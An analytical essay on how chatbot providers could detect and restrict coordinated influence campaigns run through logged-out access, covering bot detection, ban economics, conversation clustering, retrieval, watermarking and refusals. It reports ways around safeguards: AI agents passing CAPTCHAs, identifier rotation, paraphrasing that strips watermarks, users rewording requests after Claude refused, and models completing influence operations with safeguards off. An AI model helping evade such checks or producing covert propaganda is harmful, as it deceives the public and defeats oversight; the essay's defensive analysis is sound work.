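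Some people change their profiles on purpose. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan and Shafiq bought traffic from 20 services that promised realistic, undetectable visits and sent it to a test site protected by two commercial bot detectors. Across half a million requests, one detector missed 52.93% and the other 44.56%. The researchers found that altered profiles often contain contradictions, such as a browser identified as running on an iPhone with a screen size no iPhone has. Checking for these contradictions cut the evasion rate by 45% to 48%.

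The same check correctly passed 96.84% of real users and wrongly flagged the rest, about three in a hundred. Such an error, where an innocent user or session is flagged as misuse, is called a *false positive*. On a page with a million logged-out visitors a day, more than 31,000 people would be wrongly flagged daily. That might be acceptable if they only had to solve an extra puzzle, but not if they were banned.

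How someone types can also identify them, and Vekaria and colleagues cite research that linked people across devices by their keystrokes. This method would still work if someone changed their IP address, cookie and laptop, but not if they pasted in their prompt. Recording how every visitor types also seems much more intrusive than asking them to log in.

### Asking the device to vouch for itself

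*Device attestation* is harder to fake because it relies on a secret key inside the device's hardware. The service sends the device a random number, the device signs it with that key, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from genuine hardware. A simulated phone fails this check because it has no such key.

Device attestation usually shows that a device is real but not which device it is, so it isn't enough to enforce a ban. Apple's DeviceCheck can fill this gap. It lets an iPhone app's developer store two bits of information about each device on Apple's servers, where they remain even if the user deletes and reinstalls the app. A provider could use one of those bits to mark a device as banned. Someone running a misuse campaign would then need another phone, which costs far more than a new cookie. The ban would affect few innocent people, although it might still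 apply to someone who later bought the phone second-hand.

DeviceCheck works in apps, but no-login access mostly happens on web pages. In 2023 Google proposed a way for websites to request attestation from a browser, then abandoned it after critics objected that sites could use it to shut out unusual browsers and operating systems. Apple's devices can use attestation to obtain an anonymous credential for a website, a token that proves a fact about its holder without revealing who the holder is. But a provider that required attestation from every visitor would turn away many older and less common machines, and so some of the people no-login access is supposed to reach.

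### Tests meant to tell people from bots

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, such as copying distorted letters or dragging a piece into a jigsaw. Everyone who arrives without a recognised cookie has to solve one, so being a new visitor takes some effort, though the CAPTCHA doesn't identify anyone. This is an obstacle to automated use only if computers can't solve the puzzle easily.

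In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* found that the best AI agents performed far below human level on 20 types of interactive puzzle. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the basic versions, and five of the eight solved at least 97% of the distorted-text puzzles. The best score on the harder versions was 62%.

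Song and colleagues then checked how each model reached its answer. The model had to click on the right targets or drag a slider believably, as well as finish in the right place. On the eight types of puzzle with this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. So bots are easier to detect from the process than from the answer. But if the site allows retries, a model that passes 45% of the time needs only a little over two attempts on average. A site could limit attempts, but it would have to count them against an address, a cookie or a profile. Stronger models have appeared since the test, so these scores are better read as a minimum.

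Real websites combine puzzles with other defences. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test sites protected in different ways and sent 12 automated tools to them. Simple scripts that fetch pages without a browser failed every CAPTCHA and a *proof-of-work* test, which makes the visitor's computer perform a calculation before it can enter. Programs that control a real browser got through only some of the defences. Two AI agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every defence, although Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested.

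One of Cloudflare's free bot defences let in even simple scripts. The researchers who tested it traced this to their university's network addresses, which had a good reputation, while the defence blocked only traffic from known data centres. A campaign operator who rents household connections would presumably get past it too.

More encouragingly for providers, the researchers could distinguish all the AI agents from human visitors by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Agents in "stealth" mode were often easier to spot because the disguise introduced its own oddities. But the human visits all came from two Linux laptops. Real visitors vary far more, which makes it much harder to tell agents from them, and the study doesn't establish how many innocent people the method would flag on a busy site.

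Even a perfect bot test would not have stopped the opponent of the tram line, who is a person and can solve one puzzle before asking for fifty comments. Bot tests protect against automated use, so they hardly affect a campaign that takes a single afternoon. They matter more for campaigns that need thousands of sessions, but large campaigns can also pay people to solve the puzzles.

### Why a ban costs no more than a new identifier

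Suppose access to a chatbot is worth $500 to a campaign operator, and a new identifier costs ten cents. A banned operator can regain access for ten cents, so the ban costs them only ten cents. If a new identifier cost $600, the operator would give up instead and lose the $500. The penalty is therefore the smaller of what continued access is worth and what it costs to regain. The second amount includes time, trouble, and any worse treatment that new visitors receive. Even a lifetime ban can't impose a larger penalty unless the provider can reach the person behind the identifier.

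*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models a community whose members can freely change their names. Strangers meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. Each can see the other's record, but anyone can discard a bad record by taking a new name. If people trusted newcomers, cheats would keep coming back under new names. Cooperation can survive if established members treat every newcomer badly for a while, because a cheat who changes names then has to go through it again. Friedman and Resnick called this paying one's dues. They proved that when names are free and people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because they look exactly like returning cheats.

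A provider can give new account holders tight limits and raise them after months of good behaviour. On a page with no login, a visitor who clears their cookies looks new every time, so the provider has to choose between trusting strangers, which makes bans nearly worthless, and restricting everybody indefinitely. Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for entry, which shuts out people who can't afford it, and issuing each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace.

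In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur examined the same weakness from the system's side, asking whether a network can count its separate users when no central authority vouches for them. The network can give each supposed user a task that uses up computing power, on the assumption that one machine can't do the work of many. Douceur showed that someone with ten times the resources of the weakest participant the system accepts can still pass as ten participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, a single machine can pass them one after another and present any number of identities.

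A provider that puts a proof-of-work test on a chatbot page can't test all visitors simultaneously, because they arrive at different times. The calculation also has to be light enough for an old phone, which makes it trivial for a rented server. The test can require a little computation for each new identity, but it can't limit how many identities one person has.

### What a ban adds to the cost of each message

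For a campaign that goes through many identifiers, the effect of bans comes down to a simple ratio:

cost per message = cost of a new identifier ÷ messages sent before a ban

A "message" here means one piece of text for the campaign, such as a comment. If a new identifier costs ten cents and lasts for 100 messages, bans add a tenth of a cent to the cost of each message. An identifier lasts for 100 messages on average if each message has a 1% chance of triggering a ban. The added cost per message is therefore the price of an identifier multiplied by the chance of a ban.

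The table applies this to a campaign of 50,000 messages, roughly the number of posts listed in one of the Chinese "cyber special operations" reports. All the prices are assumptions.

| Cost of a new identifier | Ban after 100 messages | Ban after 10 messages | Ban after 1 message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| 10 cents | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| $1 | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

If each identifier costs ten cents and lasts for 100 messages before it is caught, the campaign pays $50. Making identifiers ten times as expensive raises this to $500, and so does catching abuse ten times as fast. Equal proportional changes have the same effect on what the operator pays, so the choice between them depends on how far the provider can take each one.

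Faster bans soon reach a limit. A campaign operator can ask for many comments in a single request, as the Kenyan user did with batches of exactly 50 tweets. Unless the model refuses, all 50 arrive before the provider has any output to judge. The provider can then at best cut the number of messages per identifier from 100 to 50, which only doubles the cost per message. If the operator asks for one comment at a time, the provider could in principle ban after one message, but it would be acting on a single harmless-looking request and would ban many innocent people. However quickly the provider acts, the cost per message can't rise above the price of one identifier. If an identifier costs one cent, this campaign would pay $500 under perfect detection.

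Making identifiers harder to get hinders a large campaign more than a small one, because a large campaign needs more of them, but it also burdens honest visitors. Suppose the provider adds a test that takes ten seconds. A campaign operator who needs 500 identifiers spends about 83 minutes on it, or almost no time if an AI agent does the work. A million honest visitors spend nearly 2,800 hours between them. A provider can demand much more effort from people opening accounts, because they do it once and then keep the account.

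For a small campaign, by contrast, faster detection has to come first. The opponent of the tram line needs only 50 comments and already has one identifier, a home connection with a browser. If the provider takes 100 messages to react, the opponent finishes before any ban, so the price of a replacement identifier is irrelevant. If it reacts after ten, the opponent needs four replacements, which cost 40 cents at ten cents each.

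These sums are small next to the budgets of professional campaigns. Even at a dollar per identifier and 100 messages each, the 50,000 messages cost $500, less than a thousandth of the $600,000 a year that one of the Rybar proposals asked for. Bans can also raise a campaign's costs only so far, because once they make a chatbot more expensive than the alternatives, a sensible operator will switch to another provider or an open-weight model. This is known as *displacement*.

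### Who these bans do stop

Many people who misuse a chatbot aren't determined or well organised. Someone who wants to post a few fake comments on a whim may give up when the page stops responding, and may not know what a cookie is. Professionals can be careless too. Several campaign operators told a chatbot who employed them, and people who do that will probably sometimes forget to change an identifier between sessions.

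A combination of weak identifiers is more useful than any one alone, because a banned campaign operator would have to change them all together. An operator who switches to a new address but keeps an old cookie links the new session to the banned one. Changing the browser profile as well risks the contradictions that Venugopalan and Shafiq found. Even services that specialise in avoiding detection failed about half the time against ordinary commercial detectors.

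The case is strongest for automation. A simple script costs almost nothing to run and can send thousands of requests, but in tests by Fayolle and colleagues, a CAPTCHA or proof-of-work challenge stopped every such script. Getting past these defences took at least a full browser, and usually an AI agent that looks at each page and decides where to click. This is slower, costs more per visit and leaves more traces. The advantage will probably shrink as agents become cheaper, but for now these defences remove the easiest way to misuse a free chatbot on a large scale.

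A provider can also require a login from a suspicious address instead of banning it. OpenAI already asks visitors on some networks to log in before they can use ChatGPT. If a hundred subscribers share the address, the innocent ones lose a little time and some privacy but can still use the model, and the campaign operator needs an account or another address.

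## Can a provider recognise a coordinated campaign from its own traffic?

A provider can recognise some large, repetitive campaigns from its own traffic. It will probably miss a small campaign spread over separate logged-out sessions, unless someone outside the company sends the provider some of its posts.

Suppose someone asks for a short comment opposing a tram line, written in the voice of a retired nurse. A retired nurse campaigning against the line might want help putting her own view into words. A student might need the comment for a class debate. An employee of a troll farm, an organisation that pays people to post under false names, might need it to meet a daily quota. All three send the same prompt and get much the same reply. They differ in how they use the comment, which the provider doesn't see, and in what they ask for in other sessions, which the provider can't link to this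 one without an account.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Imagine a chatbot page that handles 100 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 belong to campaigns. The provider has a detector that catches 90% of the campaign sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. That would be a very good detector. The check for contradictory browser profiles that Venugopalan and Shafiq tested wrongly flagged about 3% of real users. The day's flags would come out like this:

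- campaign sessions flagged: 1,000 × 90% = 900
- innocent sessions flagged: 99,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000
- share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ 100,900 ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged conversations to find one from a campaign. At a minute each, a single day's flags would take nearly 1,700 hours. Reading them would also do little to show which ones belong to a campaign, because a student's conversation and a troll farm's look the same.

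A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because catching every campaign session would add only 100 true flags. The provider needs fewer false flags. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about nine innocent sessions in a million. Any method that judges sessions one at a time has this problem, because campaigns are so rare (a low base rate).

### What linking sessions would change

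Now suppose that everyone has an account and ten sessions a day. The 1,000 campaign sessions come from 100 campaign operators, and the rest come from almost 10 million innocent users. The provider can wait until a user has five flags out of ten before acting. If false flags occur at random, an innocent user has about one chance in four trillion of collecting five in a day. Among 10 million users, that would happen roughly once in a thousand years. A campaign operator, with a 90% chance of a flag in each session, would reach five more than 99.9% of the time. The whole improvement comes from the accounts, since the detector is the same as before.

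No-login access removes that link. Addresses, cookies and device profiles can partly replace it, but a campaign operator can easily change all three, so the provider has to link sessions by their content. A hundred million sessions make about five quadrillion pairs, and the 100 campaigns account for only 4,500 of them. A comparison that wrongly matched one innocent pair in a trillion would still produce 5,000 false matches. Real comparisons would produce far more, because thousands of people ask a popular chatbot for much the same thing every day.

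Even with accounts, the thousand-year figure is too optimistic, because false flags come in clusters. A teacher may tell thirty pupils to write a letter against the tram, or journalists in one newsroom may spend an afternoon asking for summaries and headlines about it. If the detector wrongly flags one of these conversations, it will probably flag many of the others. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged whole groups of conversations about CVs, about programming questions that touched on security, and about the fighting statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, so someone who plays the game every day could collect five false flags in a day.

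Suppose one innocent user in 10,000 has a habit that sets off the detector half the time. Of these 1,000 people, about 620 would reach five flags in a day. They would outnumber the 100 campaign operators, so only about 14% of the users the provider singled out would be guilty. If the provider waited for eight flags, it would catch about 93 operators and 55 innocent people. Linking still helps a great deal, but a person has to review each case before the provider punishes anyone.

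### Grouping similar requests

Clio, a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across large numbers of conversations, revealed the classifiers' mistakes. A small language model first sums up each conversation in a phrase, for example by naming the task the user wanted done. Another model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard clustering method groups those phrases together. A larger model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Staff can browse the results without deciding in advance what to look for.

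To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, covering the 100 million sessions on the imaginary page would cost about $49,000 a day, which a large provider could afford.

For ordinary research, Clio discards any cluster that comes from only a few accounts. This rule is turned off for safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. One such investigation found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated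 prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. A tool that only matched strings of text would have missed several of these cases.

Anthropic also used Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections. A model picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

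Clio could sort logged-out conversations just as easily, since the clustering needs only text, but confirming coordination would be harder. In the keyword case, staff confirmed it by investigating the accounts. On a page with no login, they would have a cluster of requests for comments against a tram line and little to distinguish one person's fifty sessions from fifty residents' requests for help. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what users intend, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone because of a cluster. An unusual prompt repeated word for word would still reveal a campaign. The Kenyan user who applied one template to both politics and shop advertising might have been detected this way even without an account.

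A small campaign might not form a cluster at all. If staff ran Clio on a random million of the day's 100 million sessions, the sample would contain, on average, half a session from a campaign of fifty sessions. Searching only conversations about local politics would improve the odds of finding the campaign, but staff would first have to think of searching that topic.

### Keeping a memory of each user

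A provider can also look back over one user's requests, which helps when someone splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using dangerous questions, mainly about biology. They first asked a safety classifier, Llama-Guard, to judge one partial question at a time. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, and 0.76 after they trained it on examples of such requests.

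Brown and colleagues then had the monitor keep a record of each user's past requests. Keeping only the latest ones worked badly, because enough harmless requests push the suspicious ones out. So their monitor scores every request and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads this collection and judges the user as a whole. In tests on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests, Llama-3-70B improved from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama-Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. A large amount of harmless activity around the suspicious requests still raised the false positives of every model they tried.

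The method assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to a stable identifier. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined person could rotate between accounts, but point out that this takes effort and may itself look odd. They suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to get. On a no-login page, a visitor can get a new identity by clearing their cookies, and the monitor then starts again with an empty collection.

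This kind of memory may also work less well for propaganda than for biology. The parts of a dangerous biology question eventually point to something specific, but the fiftieth comment about a tram is no more alarming than the first. A monitor would have to react to the number of comments, which Brown and colleagues didn't test.

### What social networks can see

Social networks have much of the information that the chatbot provider lacks. They hold the posts, and each post usually comes from an account, even if the account's name is false.

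*Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on online deception, describes how investigators look for coordinated accounts. They list what each account has shared, such as links or hashtags, and connect accounts that have shared the same things. A rare link counts for more than a widely shared one. The method can reveal groups whose members have never openly interacted and look unremarkable individually.

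Most of these methods were developed for campaigns that copied and pasted text, but an AI model can write a different version for every account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much this affects detection. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, about a fifth of them on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Real data rarely shows which channels are coordinated, so they had a language model write campaigns and added these to their copy of the data. In a typical campaign, ten invented channels imitated the style of real ones, posted ordinary news as cover and repeated a made-up story.

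Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting found the campaigns that had those features, but did no better than chance on campaigns without them. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It scored a perfect 1.00 on every campaign whose channels repeated the story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

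The detector failed on quiet campaigns, in which each channel mentioned a vaguer story once a day. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, even though its scores of 0.87 and 0.94 still look respectable. This is the same base-rate problem, and it occurred in a population of only about 200 channels.

The innocent channels it flagged were also concentrated in certain political groups. With the threshold low enough to catch 80% of one quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis class as "alternative geopolitics" and 29% of news aggregators, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of the groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the reason for the differences is fairly clear. Aggregators relay the same agencies and allied outlets repeat each other,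 so both resemble a coordinated campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also repeated the test in a simulated Telegram, where a language model played the ordinary channels too. The meaning detector had found one kind of campaign perfectly in the real data, but it scored only about 0.6 on that kind in the simulation. The simulated campaign channels published more cover material, which explains some of the drop, but the main cause was that the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. This is a problem for a chatbot provider, because its own models wrote every reply it has stored. The provider would probably do better to compare users' prompts, at least while people still write most of them themselves.

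### Networks of AI-run personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more advanced campaign, in which each persona is an AI agent with a lasting identity and its own memory. The personas pursue one goal in different voices, with little human supervision. Detection generally relies on finding accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a network that varies its behaviour can escape it. This description is partly a forecast, but *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts had already adjusted their timing and language to resemble real communities.

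*TRACE-Bot* (2026) looks for repetitive behaviour even when the text varies. It records an account's posts, reposts and replies as a sequence and measures how much the sequence compresses. A repetitive routine compresses more than a person's less regular activity. The system combines this measure with profile details and signals in the writing. The approach is sensible on a social network, but it needs an account history, which a logged-out chat session doesn't have.

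Genuine movements can look coordinated too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes, trends and shared identity align people's behaviour without manipulation. It also cites evidence that AI agents can develop campaign-like patterns without human direction, so even a network of coordinated bots doesn't prove that somebody planned a campaign.

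People persuaded by a campaign are especially hard to tell from its members. In one part of the Telegram simulation, 15 ordinary channels picked up the campaign's story and retold it in their own words. The meaning detector wrongly flagged 11 of them (73%), compared with just over half of ordinary channels overall. A resident who finds the fake comments about the tram convincing and repeats their arguments online might look like another false persona.

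### Tracing a post back to a session

Once someone has a suspicious post, the provider can search its own records for the reply that the post came from. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this when somebody has reworded the text. The provider stores everything its model writes, compares the post with each stored reply, and reports a match if the closest one is similar enough.

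They tested the method on two collections of 15 million AI-written passages, using paraphrases by a second model. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrases in the collection based on books and 80.4% in the one based on Wikipedia. It found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases that were 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but results improved with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. A tram comment of two or three sentences should be long enough, but a one-line reply wouldn't be.

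A false-match rate of 1% is far too high for scanning the whole internet but acceptable for checking a list of suspect posts. Suppose a social network sends the provider 200 posts from accounts it distrusts, and the provider's model wrote half of them. At the rates Krishna and colleagues found, the search would return between 80 and 97 correct matches and one false one. About 99% of the matches would be right, compared with 0.9% of the flags on the imaginary chatbot page. The difference is almost entirely due to the social network's tip, which supplies a list where half the posts are AI-written.

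Those rates would probably be lower for a popular chatbot today. The Wikipedia search fell from 90.0% to 80.4% as the collection grew from one million to 15 million, and a page with 100 million sessions a day would produce that many replies in under four hours. Repeated rewording weakens the method further. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports a study in which five rounds of rewording cut accuracy by 75%, although some of those texts may no longer have meant the same thing.

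Matching a post to a session shows that the model wrote the post, which isn't an offence in itself. The retired nurse who asked for help with her own opinion would match too. But if twenty posts under twenty names all match one session, the provider has found a campaign without needing an account. If they match twenty sessions, it knows which twenty to compare and doesn't have to search five quadrillion pairs of sessions. In either case, it still won't know who the person is.

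### What a watermark can add

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's writing so that a detector can recognise it later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. A language model writes one token at a time, and several tokens would usually be acceptable. SynthID-Text draws a few candidates and uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each a score that looks random. It then picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each round. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can recalculate the scores and see that their average over a long passage is higher than chance would explain.

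Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have signed a voluntary code on how to do it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from the start.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short posts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. With a 1% false-positive rate, its detector recognised 39% of passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. Most comments under a news story are shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The EU code doesn't require a watermark on text that short, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*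 (2026), a law firm's guide to the final version.

If the tram opponent asks for all fifty comments at once, the reply may run to 3,000 tokens, and the provider should watermark it. But the opponent posts the comments separately, and each contains too little of the watermark to identify. An investigator could test the comments together, which ought to make the signal much stronger, but would first have to suspect that they belong together.

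Rewording removes most watermarks. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that a single paraphrase removed SynthID's watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which a detector had found it. The detector also found the watermark in 10 of 184 reworded texts that had never carried one. With that false positive rate, a provider shouldn't accuse anyone based on a watermark alone.

Even an intact SynthID-Text watermark carries no information about the user in the published scheme, according to Nemecek and colleagues. A provider could identify customers by giving each one a different key and checking which key matches the text. Outsiders have no way to verify Anthropic's assurance that its marks can't be traced to a person. But a logged-out visitor has no customer record, so a separate key could identify at most a session.

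Watermarks are more useful for identifying which company to ask. Someone who finds a suspicious article may not know which of a dozen chatbots wrote it. According to Freshfields, the code requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people needn't try each one. It also gives journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and law enforcement free use without volume limits. Anthropic's page describes narrower access so far, with select enterprises able to check their own Claude outputs and wider access planned. A fact-checker with a match could send the article to the right provider, which could search its stored replies.

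### What tips add and deletion takes away

Tips from outside can give a chatbot provider two things it lacks, evidence that somebody posted the text and a list of accounts that seem to act together. Tips from Meta to OpenAI, and from OpenAI to Anthropic, have already exposed campaigns that used the models through accounts. Researchers and government agencies, such as France's VIGINUM, can contribute the website names, hashtags and slogans they find. For no-login access, the wording of actual posts is the most useful, because the provider can search for it without knowing anything about the visitor.

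Most of this sharing depends on goodwill and on who happens to notice what. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence, pool limited data and publish verified reports. Nobody has shown that it would work, but common standards would at least help a provider judge a tip. That matters when the tip comes from a government, which might report real critics as a foreign campaign. The provider couldn't easily detect this from its own records, because genuine movements can also look coordinated.

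A tip is no use if the provider has already deleted the text. The opponent of the tram posts the comments over a week, and a local newspaper might take another week to become suspicious. A provider that keeps logged-out replies for only a day would find nothing. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all of ChatGPT's replies would take up about five terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk, so storage costs aren't the obstacle. But the EU code leaves internal logging optional, and some providers have promised customers not to keep the text. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio's safety runs. Duck.ai's agreements with its model providers require deletion, so there would usually be nothing to search.

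A provider could keep a numerical summary of each reply's meaning and delete the words. This would reduce the privacy risk somewhat, though the summaries would still show what each conversation was about. It would also make the search less accurate. Krishna and colleagues tested both kinds of search on heavily reworded answers from GPT-3.5, and found 85.1% of them by comparing summaries and 96.2% by comparing words.

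Summaries of whole groups carry some privacy risk too. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that its cluster descriptions can leak private details from a single chat, despite several layers of protection. Anthropic has since opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers.

For logged-out visitors, the most defensible arrangement may be for the provider to keep replies for a few weeks and search them only when someone reports a specific suspicious post. The provider would miss campaigns that nobody reports and would have to store millions of innocent conversations, but it wouldn't have to identify every visitor or read their chats in search of a campaign.

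## What can a provider restrict without knowing who is asking?

A provider can restrict what its model will write, which model and features a logged-out visitor gets, and how much text one session can produce. These controls apply to everyone, so a campaign operator can't avoid them by staying anonymous. They stop blatant requests and slow bulk production. They mostly fail against a request for a few dozen ordinary comments, because honest people ask for the same text, and an operator who is refused can try another chatbot or write the comments by hand.

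### Refusals and filters

A provider can train the model to refuse. People or other models grade its replies to sample requests, and the training makes highly graded replies more likely. After enough examples, the model also refuses similar requests it has never seen. It can consider the whole conversation, including an earlier remark that the comments it is asked to write will be posted under false names.

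A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model that sorts text into categories. It can check a request before the main model answers, and the answer before the visitor sees it. A provider can make a filter stricter on one page than on another without retraining the main model, so filters are the obvious way to treat logged-out visitors differently.

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024, it added filters for them that it said blocked prompts and replies "in a wider range of categories". It named none of the categories, as Willison pointed out at the time. A spokesperson then told TechCrunch that the extra safeguards covered content that "may be inappropriate for a signed out experience", which HotHardware's *ChatGPT No Longer Requires An Account If You Don’t Need These Features* called murky. OpenAI had considered how people might misuse a logged-out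 service, given what GPT-3.5 could do.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI Adds Free Instant ChatGPT Access for Everyone* reports a spokesperson's remark that the safeguards were meant to keep the chatbot's output "appropriate for all age levels". OpenAI has no date of birth for a visitor without an account, so the extra filters may have been mainly for protecting children.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes safeguards that reduce teenagers' exposure to sensitive or harmful content. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) lists romantic role-play, sexual content, eating disorders, dangerous activities and graphic violence among the types of content covered. Nothing on that list would block a comment about a tram line. But OpenAI hasn't said that logged-out visitors get the same protections, so we can only guess what is filtered for them.

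No provider seems to have published a fuller account since. Google lists the features that signed-out Gemini visitors lose, but it doesn't list any stricter content rules for them. Providers have some reason to keep the exact rules secret, because campaign operators could word their requests to avoid them. Naming only the categories that the extra filters cover would reveal much less, since the terms of use already list the forbidden uses. It would also show whether those filters cover political deception.

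### How often models refuse

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how its models handled 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 declined every harmful request and helped with every legitimate one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded correctly 99.8% of the time, or with one mistake in 600.

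So a good model can separate clear cases almost perfectly, but the test is too small to rule out a wrongful refusal rate that would matter on a busy service. A model that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of 300. If it received a million legitimate requests a day, it would refuse 10,000 of them.

Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a user works step by step towards an influence operation that uses fake personas and invented content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions when it releases a model, so the models should do somewhat better in real use.

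Even a 6% failure rate is a problem if people can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 46% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again, but someone who finds an approach that works can reuse it. Without accounts, the provider may not realise that the tenth attempt comes from the same person as the nine it refused.

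Refusals work best when the model can see the whole plan. Anthropic tested whether its models would plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half with the safeguards off. The opponent of the tram line, however, can ask for the comments without showing the model a plan.

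Real campaign operators also tend to carry on after a refusal. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which it links to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts. Claude refused several of the user's requests and called one fabricated dossier political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and kept building. In the Central African radio case, the user wanted to score the station's staff partly on their politics. Claude flagged this, but the user gave the criterion a neutral name and kept it. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign, the person behind the "cyber special operations" reports came back with news that it was under way.

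A model can therefore refuse most of the bad requests it gets and still stop few campaigns. The refusals may have made the Malaysian dossier less vicious, but the user didn't give up.

### Why ordinary political text is hard to block

Much of what influence campaigns ask for is routine editorial work. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. From September 2023, the site used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. It sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, which revealed parts of the prompts. Anthropic's report also describes people who used Claude to sub-edit copy for Russian state media.

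The table sets some of these requests beside honest people who might make the same ones.

| What the campaign asked for | Who else might ask |
|---|---|
| A news story rewritten in a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO (DC Weekly) | A columnist or a satirist |
| A score for how important a news story is (DC Weekly) | An editor choosing a front page |
| Latin American Spanish articles based on Telegram posts (Sputnik en Español) | A translator or a foreign correspondent |
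| Headlines, captions and voiceover scripts based on newswires (a Russian state broadcaster) | Any television newsroom |
| Voter targeting by constituency, using census and electoral data (the Malaysian platform) | A political party |

A filter that judges only the text can't tell honest users from people misusing the model. If it blocks slanted rewrites of the news, it also blocks satire, and a ban on translating partisan sources would stop journalists from using the model to read them. Such a filter also harms some honest users more than others. A resident who opposes a new tram and writes poorly, or in a second language, may have only the chatbot for help, while the council that wants the tram has a press office.

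Many people who make political content with AI aren't trying to deceive anyone. For a study also called *Generative Propaganda*, researchers interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, and fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both India and Taiwan. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. A general filter on persuasive political text would block their work along with covert campaigns.

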